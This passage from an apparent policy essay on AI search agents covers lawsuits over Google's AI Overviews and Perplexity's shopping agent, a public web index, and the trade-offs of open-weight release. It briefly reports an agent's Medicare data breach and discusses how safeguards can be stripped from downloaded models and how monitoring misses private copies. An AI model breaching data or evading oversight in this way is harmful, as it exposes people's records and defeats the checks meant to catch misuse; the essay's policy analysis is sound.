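Google has another advantage, because most publishers want to appear in its search results. Engadget's *Judge dismisses lawsuits claiming Google's AI Overviews siphon web traffic* explains that publishers can keep their pages out of AI Overviews and remain in the ordinary results. The publisher Penske Media and the education company Chegg had sued Google over AI Overviews, and Chegg argued that Google effectively forced websites to supply material for AI. Judge Mehta dismissed both lawsuits, finding that the companies had not made a convincing case under competition law.

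In a separate dispute over agents that act on websites, Amazon sued Perplexity, alleging that Perplexity's AI tool accesses Amazon's shop without permission. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reported on 1 December that a judge had dismissed some of the claims but let those about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed. A final ruling for Amazon could let shops decide whose agents may buy from them. That would affect both open and proprietary agents, but a shop could make exceptions for companies that pay it.

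### A public index

A publicly funded index would reduce the dependence on Google and Microsoft. European research institutions are using EU money to build one, the Open Web Index, which they opened to outside users in 2025. It provides the raw material for a search engine, but someone still has to rank the pages, keep the system running and pay for the computers.

An open index might not need to match Google's in size. Tech Policy Press notes that Bing's desktop results were comparable to Google's even though its index was about a fifth as large. It also notes that Google grounds Gemini with a system called FastSearch, and that the court's decision suggests a smaller set of good websites may be enough for grounding. This is encouraging for common questions, but a small index may lack the only page that answers an obscure one.

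A public index would not open locked pages either, since its crawlers need the same permission as anyone else's.

### For and against open release

Open release lets people use an agent without a subscription or a company's approval, wherever they live. The US government's order led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 for 18 days, but nobody could have disabled an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. A hospital that runs an open model can also keep patient notes on its own machines, provided it makes sure the agent does not include them in search queries.

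Openness also made it possible for Hirsch and colleagues to trace errors to particular components, and for Walters and colleagues to track a model's internal processing. Outsiders studying a proprietary product usually see only the answer and perhaps a summary of the search. If they find a fault, they have to wait for the owner to fix it, whereas anyone with the skill can retrain an open-weight model.

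The same freedom lets people remove safeguards. Anthropic can route a dangerous request to a weaker model and OpenAI can suspend an account, but once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can do neither. Some licences forbid certain uses, but they offer little protection against someone who intends to break the law.

Nobody monitors privately run copies of open agents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach, belatedly, by searching its own records. If someone's open agent had done the same thing from a home computer, only the user or Services Australia could have noticed, and Services Australia did not notice the actual breach. A developer who later discovers a fault can publish a corrected model but can't recall the old one, and people who are happy with the old version may never update it.

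How much these risks matter depends on what the model can do. The case for openness is strong for most searchers, since an agent that looks up pension rules needs little monitoring, and weaker for a model that can break into computers. But if open-weight models trail proprietary ones by six or seven months in cybersecurity, restricting the strongest proprietary models gives defenders only about half a year to repair their systems. Developers could use that time to test an open-weight model before releasing it, because they can't take it back afterwards.

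Dependence on commercial search also gives search providers a chance to stop misuse. If a customer's agent sends thousands of queries about ways into a particular company's network, the provider can see them and close the account. It would see far less if the agent used a private copy of a public index. But such queries are poor evidence of misuse, because a security team checking its own network would send many of the same ones. Looking for them would also mean reading everyone else's searches.
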